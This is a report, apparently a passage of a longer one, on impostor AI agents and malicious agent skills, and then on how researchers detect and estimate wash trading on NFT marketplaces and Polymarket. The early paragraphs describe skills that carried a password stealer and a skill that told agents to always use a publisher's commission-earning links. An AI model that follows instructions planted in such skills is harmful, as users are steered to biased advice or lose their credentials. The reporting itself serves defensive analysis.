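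Even a correct match doesn't show theft. Skills usually have no field for declaring that one builds on another, so developers copy a file, adapt it and publish the result. Zhu and colleagues also identified 22 skills that carried ClawHavoc's password stealer. The skills most similar to these usually contained the same useful instructions without the malware, which suggests that the attackers had added it to working skills. A registry that deleted every skill resembling the malicious ones would have deleted honest developers' work too.

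Image matching has no equivalent for a service that runs on its owner's server, because customers never see the code. They can compare only the replies, and two honest sellers of wheat prices should give the same ones. A fake Grain Watch could even forward each request to the real one and resell the answer for two cents. Comparing replies would not distinguish it from a legitimate reseller, since both would match the original.

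Ma and colleagues tested NFT imitators for commercial collapse, but those tests don't help here either, because most registered agents list no service and so have no trade that could collapse.

### What a signature or a domain proves

Because fakes are hard to detect with software, another approach is to have genuine sellers prove who they are. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, recommends that registries tie each server to a cryptographic key or certificate and reserve the names of popular servers.

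A signature shows that the signer holds a particular secret key. ERC-8004 requires one when an agent's owner names a new payment wallet, so the owner can't name a wallet they don't control. A returning customer can check that the same key still controls Grain Watch, although the owner may have sold the key or lost it to a thief. A new customer learns much less, because an impostor's key also produces valid signatures and neither key is tied to a company's name. An agent's file can also list its identities on other chains, but nobody verifies these links, so an impostor on Base could list the real Grain Watch on Ethereum as its own identity.

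A domain proof connects an agent to a website, for example through a file on the site that names the agent. This is strong evidence for a customer who already knows the firm's web address. It is weaker for anyone else, because an impersonator can buy a similar address and get a valid certificate for it. Xiong and colleagues write that the web's certificate system "authenticates domains, not conduct".

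ERC-8126, a proposed Ethereum standard, would add independent checks of an agent's contract, images, code, web service and wallet. The web check covers whether the service responds, has a valid certificate and has common security flaws. The wallet check looks for past transactions and for entries in databases of known threats. An impostor with a working website and a few weeks of payments could pass both, and none of the five checks tests whether the agent has any right to its name. The overall risk score is an average, which can hide a serious problem. An agent that scores 5 on three checks and 85 on a fourth, where 100 is the worst, gets 25 overall, which the proposal labels "Moderate".

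Identity proofs would still have made ClawHavoc harder to carry out. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that no marketplace ties a publication to a verified identity, so nobody could have told the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the missing pieces that other safeguards depend on.

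But a seller can use its real identity and still be dishonest. One of the five skills that Unit 42 reported, money-radar, offered advice on banks, brokers and crypto exchanges. Before answering any question, it fetched a list of about 60 products from an outside website and told the agent to always use the links in that list, which earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the list at any time without updating the skill. Proof of identity would have confirmed who published money-radar, but would not have revealed that the publisher earned commissions from its advice.

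## How is wash trading found on a public ledger, and why do the estimates disagree?

On the ledger, a wash trade looks like any other sale, in which one wallet pays and the other hands over a token. Unlike a copied drawing, it has no original for software to compare it with, so investigators have to use the pattern of sales and the source of the buyers' money to infer that one person was on both sides.

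Researchers who studied Ethereum NFTs this way have published wash trading totals between $8.9 million and $3.4 billion. Much of the difference arises because the largest total includes the first nine days of LooksRare, a marketplace that opened after two of the other studies had stopped collecting data. The rest comes mostly from how much evidence each team required to count a trade, though a few of the figures look like errors.

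### Following one NFT around a loop

La Morgia and colleagues, who produced the $3.4 billion estimate, drew a separate graph for each NFT. Every wallet that had held it was a point, and every sale or transfer was an arrow from the old owner to the new, labelled with the time, the price and the contract involved. An NFT usually moves in one direction, from its creator to a buyer and then to the next buyer. Their program searched for strongly connected components, which are groups of wallets where you can follow the arrows from any wallet to any other. Such a group can form only if the NFT came back to someone who had already owned it.

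Suppose Tom, who earlier traded an NFT between two of his wallets, now uses three, called Red, Blue and Green. He first sends each of them 6 ether from a savings wallet. The ledger then records these sales:

| Day | Seller | Buyer | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stranger | Red | 1 ether |
| 2 | Red | Blue | 5 ether |
| 3 | Blue | Green | 5 ether |
| 4 | Green | Red | 5 ether |
| 5 | Red | Newcomer | 4 ether |

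Red, Blue and Green form a loop with 15 ether of sales. The stranger and the newcomer are outside it because the NFT never returned to them. The loop alone doesn't prove wash trading, since three friends might really have bought and sold the same NFT, so La Morgia and colleagues looked for signs that one person controlled the wallets.

One sign of wash trading is a zero net position. Each of Tom's three wallets paid 5 ether and received 5 ether within the loop, so apart from fees nobody gained, lost or took a risk. Another sign is a common funder, here the savings wallet, which funded the others before the loop began. The wallets may also share an exit. If Blue and Green send their ether to the same wallet after the last trade, that wallet probably belongs to whoever ran the scheme.

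Tom could evade the funder test, which ignores exchanges, by withdrawing the ether for each wallet from an exchange. He would also have to take the proceeds out through an exchange, or the exit test would catch him. Some wash traders do seem to fund their wallets this way. The exit test alone identified 2,777 of the cases that La Morgia and colleagues confirmed, and they suspect that exchanges supplied the money in many of these.

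### From 905,562 suspects to 12,413 cases

Most loops turned out to have nothing to do with wash trading:

| Step | NFTs still under suspicion |
|---|---|
| Find every NFT with a loop | 905,562 |
| Remove the wallets of exchanges and other services | 318,500 |
| Remove smart contracts | 305,314 |
| Drop loops in which nobody paid anything | 13,156 |

Service wallets create false loops because they deal with so many people. A marketplace that holds NFTs for its sellers, for instance, receives tokens from thousands of customers and sends tokens out. La Morgia and colleagues removed the services labeled on Etherscan, along with the null address, which nobody controls. New tokens appear to come from the null address, and people send tokens there to destroy them, so an NFT that someone mints and later destroys makes a loop.

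Smart contracts cause the same problem on a smaller scale, for example when players deposit NFTs in a game and take them out again. Loops without payment were by far the most common of the remaining loops. They can arise when an owner moves an NFT to a safer wallet and back, and they don't inflate anyone's sales figures because no money changes hands.

The tests for common control then confirmed 11,454 cases. La Morgia and colleagues added 942 in which a wallet had sold an NFT to itself, and 17 in which the same group of wallets had already been caught wash trading another NFT. The total of 12,413 cases is about 94% of the paid loops. Nearly 60% of these cases involved only two wallets.

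A confirmation rate that high could mean that the filters had left almost nothing but wash trades, or that the tests were easy to pass. The funder test is easy to pass when the funder is inside the loop, as it was in 6,260 of the 7,839 cases with a common funder. An outside wallet must have funded at least two of the participants, but a participant need only have sent money to one other, at any time before the NFT started moving. If Ana once repaid Ben for dinner in ether, and a year later sold him an NFT and bought it back, this would count as a confirmed wash trade.

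The method can also miss wash trades. Tom could avoid forming a loop by selling the NFT to a new wallet of his own every time. La Morgia and colleagues argue that this is very expensive, and that trying to detect it would produce many false alarms because it looks almost exactly like normal trading. But much of the expense is gas, which costs far less on chains such as Base.

### Six studies of the same trade

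Other teams have searched for NFT wash trading with different rules. In *NFT Wash Trading*, von Wachter, Jensen and colleagues (2022) flagged loops without checking who had funded the wallets, as well as chains of sales that took less than 12 hours with the price moving no more than 5%. In *The Dark Side of NFTs*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for loops of rapid trades, sales in which the seller sent the buyer money shortly before or after, and runs of at least three sales reserved for particular buyers.

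*Unveiling Wash Trading in Popular NFT Markets* (Niu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used loops and other repeated patterns to compare four marketplaces. *Can AI Detect Wash Trading?* (Hemenway Falk, Tsoukalas and Zhang, 2023) applied four filters to every sale on three marketplaces and counted a sale if any filter flagged it. The fourth filter flags sales whose buyer and seller share a funder.

| Study | Period | Sample | What counted | Estimate |
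|---|---|---|---|---|
| La Morgia and colleagues | July 2015 to January 2022 | Ethereum NFTs of the main technical standard | Paid loops with a sign of common control | $3.4 billion |
| Das and colleagues | June to December 2021 | Seven marketplaces | Frequent trading in loops, or links through payments or free transfers | $96.9 million |
| Von Wachter and colleagues | January 2018 to November 2021 | 52 leading collections | Loops and rapid chains | Up to $149.5 million, 2.04% of sales |
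| Chen and colleagues | Up to at least August 2022 | 285 popular collections | Quick loops, funded purchases and runs of reserved sales | $8.9 million, 0.12% of value |
| Niu and colleagues | 2022 to 2023 | OpenSea, Blur, LooksRare and X2Y2 | Loops and repeated patterns | 2.6% of sales |
| Hemenway Falk and colleagues | December 2021 to March 2024 | OpenSea, Blur and LooksRare | Any of four filters | 32.7% of sales |

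The last two percentages pool all the marketplaces in each study. Hemenway Falk and colleagues instead report about 38%, which weights the three marketplaces equally even though OpenSea had 85% of the sales.

The $3.4 billion is much less of an outlier than it seems. LooksRare, which paid traders rewards for volume, opened on 10 January 2022, and La Morgia and colleagues' data end on 18 January. Those nine days account for $3.32 billion of their total. Without LooksRare, the remaining six and a half years total about $88 million, slightly less than the $96.9 million that Das and colleagues found in half a year and well below von Wachter and colleagues' $149.5 million.

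Chen and colleagues' total is harder to explain, because their data run past January 2022. La Morgia and colleagues attribute $2.1 billion of wash trading to a single collection, Meebits. Chen and colleagues' total is $8.9 million for 285 collections, including Meebits. Their introduction describes two suspicious sales of one Meebit between the same two wallets, for 14,700 and 15,000 WETH, a token with the same value as ether. At about $3,373 per ether, the price in one of La Morgia and colleagues' LooksRare cases, the first sale alone was worth nearly $50 million, so the total can't include either sale. The error may come from their data source, OpenSea's feed, which they say sometimes mislabels sales and transfers. A sale recorded as a transfer would have no price.

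Niu and colleagues put OpenSea's total volume at 37 billion ether, about 6,000 times what Hemenway Falk and colleagues found for a similar number of sales. Niu and colleagues' estimate that wash trades made up 25.1% of OpenSea's value depends on that total, so it isn't usable. Their count of sales is more believable because it doesn't depend on prices.

The definitions also include trades made for other reasons. In the collection OG:Crystal, the artwork changes each time someone new buys it, until it locks after seven generations or two months, so owners sold their crystals back and forth to improve them. Chen and colleagues counted 9,412 instances of wash trading in this collection, compared with 99 in the next highest. The sales inflated the volume, but most of these owners probably weren't trying to create the appearance of demand or to collect reward tokens. A detector that uses only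 the ledger can't distinguish them from traders who were trying to do those things.

### How much does a common funder prove?

Estimates for a single marketplace differ most for OpenSea. Niu and colleagues flagged 0.5% of about 22 million sales there, while Hemenway Falk and colleagues flagged 31.2% of a similar number. Most of the gap comes from Hemenway Falk and colleagues' common-funder filter, which alone flagged 5.6 million sales, or 25.9%. Their filter for wallets that bought the same NFT at least three times flagged 6.9%, and their filter for back-and-forth trades flagged 0.56%, about the same share as Niu and colleagues' whole method.

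La Morgia and colleagues used a common funder to confirm suspicions about wallets that were already in a paid loop. If one wallet had sent ether to both the buyer and the seller, Hemenway Falk and colleagues counted the sale as a wash trade on that evidence alone, even if the two never dealt with each other again.

This test can wrongly flag a sale between strangers if the same wallet has sent money to both. Suppose a payment company with no label on Etherscan has sent ether to 10,000 customers. Those customers form almost 50 million possible pairs, and the filter would flag an NFT sale between any of them. Hemenway Falk and colleagues removed smart contracts and wallets labelled as exchanges, but a list of labels is never complete. They call their estimate conservative because they traced only payments in ether, and only one step back. Those limits suggest the estimate misses some wash trades,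 but they don't make the flagged sales any more likely to be fake.

The funder test can flag honest customers of unlabelled payment companies, and it can also miss careful wash traders. Das and colleagues warn that mixers hide the link between a funder and the wallets it supplied by pooling many people's money so that nobody can tell who paid whom.

The choice of method matters much less when the wash trading is blatant. La Morgia et al., Niu et al. and Hemenway Falk et al. estimated that wash trades made up between 85% and 96% of the value traded on LooksRare.

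### Looking for fakes without seeing the wallets

Ordinary cryptocurrency exchanges keep most trades in their own databases and publish only prices and amounts. Researchers can't trace wallets from this data, so they have tested whether the published numbers look like those of genuine trading.

One test uses Benford's law, which describes the first digits of numbers in many large collections, such as populations or payments. About 30.1% start with 1 and 4.6% start with 9. The expected share of numbers that start with digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d). The law tends to hold for amounts that vary over several orders of magnitude, because an amount has to double to get from 1 to 2 but needs to grow by only about 11% to get from 9 to 10. Amounts that a person or a simple program made up often don't follow it.

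Another test looks at whether trade amounts are round. People like to buy amounts such as 1 or 0.5 bitcoin, whereas a program generating fake trades may choose amounts such as 0.7342. Hemenway Falk and colleagues describe a version in which an amount is round if its last nonzero digit is worth more than 1% of the total. By that rule 2.1 is round, because the final 0.1 is about 5% of it, and 1.135 isn't, because the final 0.005 is less than 0.5% of it.

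In *Crypto Wash Trading* (2021), Cong, Li, Tang and Yang compared 3 regulated exchanges with 26 unregulated ones during four months of 2019. They assumed that the regulated exchanges had little wash trading and used them to estimate the normal ratio of unrounded to rounded trading. If that ratio is one to one and an unregulated exchange reports $10 million of rounded trades and $50 million of unrounded ones, the method treats the extra $40 million, two-thirds of the exchange's volume, as fake. The paper estimated that wash trading averaged more than 70% of volume on the unregulated exchanges.

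*Beyond the Surface* (2023), a paper on detecting NFT wash trading, cites that number as 70% of the volume in cryptocurrency trading, without mentioning that it applied only to unregulated exchanges. The estimate is also affected by anything besides fraud that makes trade sizes less round. For example, an exchange with many honest trading programs would have more unrounded trades than one where people type in their own orders.

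Hemenway Falk and colleagues tried these tests on NFT sales and compared the results with their own filters. The round-number test, applied to prices because NFTs sell one at a time, estimated that 12.6% of Blur's value was wash trading, while the filters found 58.2%. For OpenSea, the test's estimate was too high, at 51.9% against 26.4%. Its average over the three marketplaces was 47%, against 60% from the filters, but the averages are this close only because the errors partly cancel out. Benford's law didn't help, because legitimate NFT sales didn't follow it either.

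The team then adjusted the definition of a round price separately for each marketplace, which cut the error for LooksRare from 19 percentage points to 1. But they chose whichever definition brought the result closest to their filters. The improvement shows that the round-number test can match the filters after adjustment, which wouldn't help someone studying an exchange where the wallets are hidden and there are no filters to match.

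### Scoring wallets by the company they keep

Loop detection works well for NFTs because each one is unique, so an observer can trace it back to where it started. It works less well on Polymarket, a prediction market whose shares pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. All the shares in one outcome are interchangeable, and traders can buy any number of them. *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges* (2021) handles interchangeable tokens by searching for sets of trades after which nobody's holdings have changed. Sirolly, Ma and colleagues applied that method to Polymarket in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2026) and found that it missed much of the activity they considered suspicious, because the shares didn't return to where they started.

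In one market, for example, a wallet bought 95 shares from an outsider. The shares then went through a chain of 985 trades among 16 wallets within about a day, and the last wallet sold them to outsiders.

Sirolly and colleagues base their own method on the observation that wash traders usually close their positions quickly, to avoid tying up money, and trade mostly with others who do the same. Each wallet starts with a score equal to the share of its trading that took place in markets where it had closed a position. The program then repeatedly recalculates every score as half the starting score plus half the average score of the wallet's trading partners, weighted by volume, until the scores settle.

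Two wallets that trade only with each other and always close their positions both start with a score of 1 and stay there. A market maker, a trader who constantly buys and sells to earn the small difference between buying and selling prices, also closes its positions and starts at 1. Suppose its customers trade only with it and hold all their bets to the end, so they start at 0. The market maker's final score is half of 1 plus half of the customers' final score, and theirs is half of the market maker's. That gives the market maker two-thirds and the customers one-third.

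The program flags a trade if both wallets score above a cutoff, which it sets for each market between 0.8 and 0.99. It chooses the cutoff at which the suspects, meaning the wallets that score above it, trade least with outsiders. If the suspects do more than 10% of their trading with outsiders at every cutoff, it flags nothing in that market. It therefore won't flag the market maker, but it might flag two honest programs that traded mostly with each other.

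Sirolly and colleagues flagged nearly 25% of all Polymarket volume from November 2022 to October 2025 as wash trading, along with 14% of the 1.26 million wallets. The flagged share of weekly volume peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. Polymarket charged no trading fees at the time, and many traders expected an airdrop.

Some evidence for these figures comes from data the scoring doesn't use. Two hundred wallets with display names beginning "MAY" traded almost entirely with each other, exchanging more than 116 million shares and together losing $57.86. Direct transfers of money between wallets also linked many of the flagged groups. But the method misses some schemes. A wallet called monasa sold 12,000 shares to three partners and bought them back 280 times, with new partners each time. The program didn't flag it because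 it always kept at least 3,000 shares and so never closed its position during the trading.

Two other studies of Polymarket used simpler rules and flagged a much smaller share of the trading. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026) counted only trades that a wallet made with itself, or that two wallets reversed within 128 blocks (about four minutes). The median share across 600 markets was 0.97%, which the paper presents as a lower bound. This figure isn't directly comparable with 25% of total volume, because the median can stay close to zero while the total is large if the fake trades are concentrated in a few busy markets.

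*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) excluded buyers who traded mostly with very few partners. It squared the share of a wallet's trading that went to each partner and added up the squares, so a wallet with one partner scores 1 and a wallet that splits its trading evenly between two scores 0.5. The rule excluded 17.7% of wallets but only 3.9% of the money spent. Many of those wallets may have belonged to people who placed one small bet and so had only one partner. The paper used the rule as a precaution in a study of betting odds, where wrongly excluding a few casual users does little harm. But 17.7% would probably be far too high as an estimate of the share of Polymarket users who are wash traders.

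### What the detectors have been tested on

Nobody has a list of the real wash trades on Ethereum or Polymarket, so nobody knows what share of them any of these methods finds, or how often a method flags honest traders. Das and colleagues manually checked 100 of the cases their program had flagged and judged all 100 to be genuine wash trades. But they counted a case as genuine if a few wallets had traded a few NFTs many times, or if the wallets had a common funder, and the program had selected cases on much the same grounds. The check therefore shows that the program applied its rules correctly, but leaves open whether those rules identify wash traders.

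The same problem affects the AI model that Hemenway Falk and colleagues built, which came within about two percentage points of their filters on every marketplace. They trained the model on sales that the filters had labelled, so if the common-funder filter wrongly flags customers of a payment company, the model will tend to flag them too.

The nearest thing to ground truth comes from Mt. Gox, once the largest bitcoin exchange. When it collapsed in 2014, hackers published its internal records, including the account numbers on both sides of each trade. Aloosh and Li (2023), in *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading*, found more than 115,000 trades in which the same account was both buyer and seller, over 2% of all trades between June 2011 and May 2013. They used these trades to test the indirect methods. Benford's law and the clustering of trades at round sizes both correctly indicated wash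 trading, but a test based on the largest trades indicated the opposite.

A proper test needs both confirmed wash trades and confirmed honest ones, and even these records supply only the first. They show some trades that an account certainly made with itself, but they can't confirm that any trade was honest, because one person could open several Mt. Gox accounts. Aloosh and Li also warn that Mt. Gox was an early exchange with little competition, so wash trading elsewhere may look different.

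Criminal and civil cases are another source. *Outsourced Cryptocurrency Wash Trading* (2024) draws on US enforcement records of clients who hired someone to fake their trading. In these cases, researchers know who controlled the accounts and what the client had asked for. But the cases include only people who were caught, so a detector trained on them might miss anyone more careful.

Without ground truth, an estimate described as a lower bound may be too high. Von Wachter and colleagues call their 2.04% a lower bound because their rules miss sophisticated schemes, but they also say that any or all of the flagged trades may be authentic. If many are, the true figure could be below 2.04%. A lower bound requires near certainty that the flagged trades are wash trades, and among the methods here, only those that count trades between an account and itself come close to that.

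A single method's estimates are more reliable for tracking changes in wash trading than for measuring its total. If Sirolly and colleagues' program wrongly flags a fixed 3% of Polymarket's trading every week, then an estimate of 60% should be 57%, but the fall to below 5% is still large. This reasoning fails if honest trading changes, because a wave of new trading programs that mostly traded with each other would raise the scores even if wash trading stayed the same.

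## Why did wash trading flourish on some marketplaces and not others?

The marketplaces with the most wash trading paid people to trade. LooksRare and X2Y2 gave out reward tokens every day in proportion to each user's trading volume, and by every estimate wash trades made up more than four-fifths of the value traded on each. OpenSea did not pay users for volume and had far less wash trading.

The table compares shares of value from two studies with a count from a third source. La Morgia and colleagues' shares cover the period up to January 2022, and Niu and colleagues' cover 2022 and 2023. The count comes from *NFT Wash Trading on Ethereum* (Alsie L., 2022), an article from the blockchain-data company Dune.

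| Marketplace | Paid users for | La Morgia and colleagues | Niu and colleagues | Alsie L. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LooksRare | Trading volume | 84.8% | 94.5% | 98% |
| X2Y2 | Trading volume | Not yet open | 84.2% | 87% |
| Element | Use, through an airdrop | – | – | 66% |
| Sudoswap | Use, through an airdrop | – | – | 11% |
| Rarible | Trading volume | 2.6% | – | – |
| OpenSea | Nothing | 0.5% | – | 2.4% |
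| Foundation | Nothing | None found | – | Insignificant |

The table leaves out Niu and colleagues' figure for OpenSea because it is unusable. Like Hemenway Falk and colleagues, Alsie L. looked for traders with shared funders, but compared only the wallets that first sent ether to each trader. Alsie L. flagged under 1% of OpenSea's sales, far fewer than Hemenway Falk and colleagues did.

Rarible also paid for volume, yet its figure is only 2.6%, which other evidence suggests is too low. According to the crypto research firm Delphi Digital, Rarible's rewards were once worth more than its fees, and its share of NFT volume reached 41% in December 2020, mostly through wash trading. Das and colleagues found about as much wash trading on Rarible as on OpenSea in the second half of 2021, although OpenSea was 21 times larger. La Morgia and colleagues' search for loops covered only one type of token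 and may have missed much of Rarible's wash trading.

The contrast alone doesn't prove that rewards caused the wash trading, because LooksRare and X2Y2 were also new and had few genuine customers. The timing is better evidence. Chen and colleagues found that wash trading in popular collections peaked on 11 January 2022, the day after LooksRare opened. In Meebits, the collection with the most wash trades at the peak, nearly 93% of trades took place on LooksRare.

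The trades also look like attempts to collect rewards. La Morgia and colleagues found 9,407 wash-traded NFTs on OpenSea, with about $7,500 in wash trades per NFT, and 534 on LooksRare, with about $6.2 million per NFT. While someone who wants an NFT to look popular needs believable prices, someone collecting rewards wants as much volume as possible from as few transactions as possible, because gas costs about the same whatever the price. In one case, two wallets traded the same NFT eight times in under an hour for a total of 5,734 ether and paid 0.36 ether in gas.

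### When wash trading pays

Each day, LooksRare divided a fixed number of tokens among its users in proportion to their trading. Call the value of the day's tokens R, the marketplace's fee rate f and the total volume that day V. If Tom adds wash trades worth *a*, he receives *a* × R/V in tokens and pays *a* × f in fees. Ignoring gas, his profit is

*a* × (R/V − f),

which is positive as long as V is less than R/f. Wash trading therefore pays until the total volume, genuine and fake together, reaches about R/f.

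Suppose a marketplace gives out $1 million of tokens a day, charges 2% and has $20 million of genuine daily volume, so R/f is $50 million. Before anyone wash trades, each dollar of volume earns 5 cents in tokens and costs 2 cents in fees, so Tom's first wash trades make him about 3 cents per dollar. As he and his imitators trade more, they spread the same tokens over more volume. Once they have added $30 million, each dollar earns 2 cents, which only covers the fee, and nobody gains by adding more. By then, 60% of the volume is fake.

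Competition pushes volume towards the $50 million ceiling. If Tom were the only wash trader, he would do best to stop at about $11.6 million, because beyond that his extra trades would dilute his own rewards by more than they earned. But anyone can make a wallet, so others would join in, and lack of money wouldn't keep many of them out. La Morgia and colleagues note that a trader can use a flash loan, which is repaid within the same transaction, to buy an NFT from their own second wallet.

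Genuine volume also makes wash trading less profitable. If this marketplace already had $50 million in genuine volume, a wash trader could gain nothing. The marketplaces most vulnerable to wash trading are new ones that offer generous rewards because they have few customers, as LooksRare did.

Two sets of LooksRare figures fit the formula well. NFTgators' *LooksRare Volume Continues to Fall as Tiered Rewards System Loses Its Sparkle* (2022) gives the maximum reward in the first 30 days as 2,866,500 LOOKS, the marketplace's token, per day. At $3.84 each, the price in the eight-trade case, that was $11 million, so R/f was about $550 million, roughly equal to the average daily volume in that period. The match is partly luck, because the token's price moved a lot that month.

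The other figures come from a LooksRare post reproduced in *The hot NFT marketplace challenging OpenSea is pretty much users selling tokens* (Kharif, 2022). On its 79th day, LooksRare gave out LOOKS worth $3.4 million and passed on $3.4 million in trading fees, paid in WETH, to holders of its token. Total fees therefore equaled total rewards, which happens when volume reaches R/f. At a 2% fee, that implies about $170 million of trading that day. According to the data firm CryptoSlam, wash trades had made up about 95% of the site's volume since launch.

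### What wash traders earned and lost

La Morgia and colleagues estimated profits by subtracting marketplace fees and gas from the value of the tokens each group of wallets claimed. Of 457 LooksRare operations that claimed rewards, 365 made money, just under 80%. Their abstract's figure of more than 80% is true only if Rarible's 107 successes out of 113 are included. The successful LooksRare operations gained an average of $1.055 million, and the 92 failures lost an average of $3,374. Another 75 never claimed their tokens, perhaps because claiming cost more than the tokens were worth. Counting those as failures lowers the success rate to about 69%.

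The million-dollar average is probably much too high. La Morgia and colleagues estimate that the successful operations gained about $417 million in total. But their data cover only LooksRare's first nine days, when the marketplace could have given out at most 25.8 million LOOKS for trading. Those tokens were worth about $99 million at $3.84 each, and would have had to sell for more than $16 each to produce the reported gain, even before fees.

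The likely cause is how La Morgia and colleagues matched rewards to trades. They credited each operation with the first claim its wallets made afterwards, regardless of which trades had earned it. If a wallet wash traded five NFTs and then claimed once, the same tokens could have been counted five times. The same problem seems to have affected the Rarible results, where successful operations traded 3.54 ether on average and supposedly gained $31,226, far more than the total value of their trades.

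The eight-trade case is more believable. The two wallets claimed tokens worth $1.49 million and paid about $388,000 in fees and gas, for a profit of $1.1 million. Their claim was nearly 14% of one day's maximum, which implies total volume of about $143 million that day, roughly a quarter of the break-even level. Such large profits lasted only until enough other people noticed them.

Without reward tokens, a wash trader has to find a real buyer at the inflated price. On OpenSea, SuperRare and Decentraland, which paid no rewards, La Morgia and colleagues found no later sale to an outsider in 7,564 of 11,690 cases. In the other 4,126, the sale price was higher than the wash trader's purchase price about 65% of the time, but only 50.4% of the sales were profitable after fees and gas. The average profit was 1.72 ether and the average loss 0.65, so the sellers as a group still made money. One seller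 bought an NFT for 0.99 ether, moved it around three wallets at rising prices and sold it for 14.85.

Chen and colleagues found that about 60% of the wash traders they studied recovered their marketplace fees on resale. Neither result shows that wash trading raised prices, since many NFTs gained value in 2021 without wash trading. Both leave out people who paid fees and never found a buyer, so someone starting to wash trade was less likely to succeed than these rates suggest.

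### What happened when rewards and fees changed

On 9 February 2022, LooksRare's first reward period ended, and the daily allocation fell by a little over half, to 1,361,587.5 LOOKS. The crypto news site Forkast reported that volume fell by more than 50% overnight early that month, as the formula predicts. But the developers were cashing out their earnings at about the same time, and the token's price fell almost 60% from 10 February. A lower token price also shrinks R, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop in volume came from the smaller allocation.

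The fake share barely moved at first. Niu and colleagues found that it stayed above 92% from January to April 2022. The formula predicts this when rewards are very large compared with genuine trading. If the marketplace in the illustration gave out $10 million a day, wash trades would be 96% of its volume, and halving the reward would halve the wash volume but reduce the share only to 92%. The share falls quickly only when the ceiling gets close to genuine volume. LooksRare cut its allocation again in May, and by January 2023 the share had fallen to 69.5% from a peak of 98.2%.

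*Non-fungible token transactions* (2022) reported that LooksRare had also raised fees and limited its daily rewards to discourage wash trading, yet many people still seemed to be doing it. Some of its other changes probably did nothing to discourage them. In October 2022, according to The Block's *LooksRare becomes latest NFT marketplace to nix royalties*, sellers began to receive 95% of the trading rewards instead of half, but someone who owns both the buying and selling wallets collects the full reward however it is split.

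Dropping royalties may even have helped wash traders. On LooksRare, creators' royalties were typically 5% to 10% of the price, according to Coinspeaker's *NFT Marketplace LooksRare Tops $110M in Trading Volume One Day After Launch*. In the illustration, adding a 5% royalty to the 2% fee lowers the ceiling from $50 million to about $14 million. That is less than the genuine volume, so reward farming wouldn't be profitable.

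Traders could avoid royalties by choosing collections that didn't charge them, and three collections, Meebits, Terraforms and Loot, accounted for about 88% of the LooksRare wash trading that La Morgia and colleagues found. One NFT investor, who examined only a handful of collections for *NFTDisk* (2023), a paper on a tool for visualising wash trades, had the impression that rewards promoted wash trading and royalties restrained it.

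The evidence on marketplace fees alone is thinner. X2Y2 charged 0.5%, which makes the ceiling four times as high as a 2% fee does for the same rewards, but its wash share was slightly lower than LooksRare's. La Morgia and colleagues suggest that Foundation had no wash trading because it charged 15%. But Foundation also paid no rewards, and SuperRare and Decentraland, which also paid none, had wash shares below 0.3%. Alsie L. mentions that volume on some trading pairs at Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange, rose suddenly after it removed fees, and takes this as a clear sign of wash trading. The sign is weaker than that, because free trading also attracts honest customers.

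### Blur paid for bids

Blur, which opened to the public in October 2022, charged no trading fee, according to the analytics firm Nansen. With f at zero, the formula has no ceiling, so if Blur had paid for volume, only the cost of gas would have limited wash trading. Blur instead promised tokens to people who listed NFTs for sale or bid on them. A third group qualified through past trading on Ethereum, but Blur excluded wash trades when calculating their share.

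This seemed to work at first. *NFT Wash Trading on Ethereum part 2* (Alsie L., 2023) flagged 11% of Blur's volume as wash trading and 1.56% of its trades, a share of trades close to that on marketplaces that paid traders nothing. Four days after that article, Blur issued its token and people could see what their points might be worth. *Ethereum had over US$635 mln in NFT wash trades in April* (Forkast, 2023) used CryptoSlam's data and reported that wash trades made up over 85% of Ethereum NFT sales by value on 20 February, 66% in March and nearly 60% in April. It named Blur's points as the main cause.

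Rewarding bids can lead to trades because sellers sometimes accept them. A trader who bids high to earn points will end up with NFTs, and can sell them to another bidder who is also after points. The same NFT could pass around a group of such traders many times without anyone trading with themselves. CryptoSlam's detection method is proprietary, so it's hard to tell how many of the flagged trades were like this. Alsie L. admits that the Dune filter is sometimes too strict with traders who buy back an NFT they recently sold. Niu and colleagues, who studied a longer period, estimated Blur's wash share at 29.9%, about half of Hemenway Falk and colleagues' figure.

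### What detection added

Detection can discourage reward farmers only if it affects their rewards. CryptoSlam removed $8 billion of LooksRare wash trades from its published market figures in 2022 and nearly half a billion dollars of Blur trades in February 2023, but the trades continued. LooksRare calculated rewards from its own daily volume, so farmers lost nothing when CryptoSlam excluded their trades. Such exclusions could matter more to people who wash trade to push a collection up the rankings. Alsie L. reports that this kind of wash trading became so serious among NFTs on the Solana blockchain that OpenSea excluded those collections from its overall rankings, but gives no figures for the effect.

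La Morgia and colleagues suggest that marketplaces refuse rewards to wash traders. The formula shows what share of wash trades a marketplace would have to catch if losing the reward were the only penalty. In the illustration, wash traders would stop once the marketplace caught 60% of their trades, because rewards of 5 cents per dollar on the remaining 40% would only cover the fees of 2 cents per dollar on all their trades. The required detection rate always equals the share of volume that would be fake without any detection. That share was about 95% for LooksRare, so the marketplace would have had to catch 19 out of 20 wash trades to stop the farming, without refusing rewards to too many honest customers.

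Harsher penalties reduce the accuracy needed. Javarone, Leonardos and Ventre (2026), in *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms*, model a reward paid per identity instead of per dollar traded, with a waiting period before payment. The issuer makes random checks while the user waits, and if it catches one of a farmer's identities, the farmer loses the rewards from all of them and pays a penalty. Leaving aside claims that lapse during the wait, farming never pays if

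reward ≤ cost of an identity + T × L × F.

Here T is the number of periods in the wait, F is the penalty, and L is −ln(1 − p), where p is the chance of catching a given identity in one period. If the reward is $100, an identity costs $10 and the chance of detection is 20% in each of five periods, a penalty of about $81 is enough. Doubling the wait halves that to about $40. LooksRare and X2Y2 calculated rewards every 24 hours, which left little time for checks.

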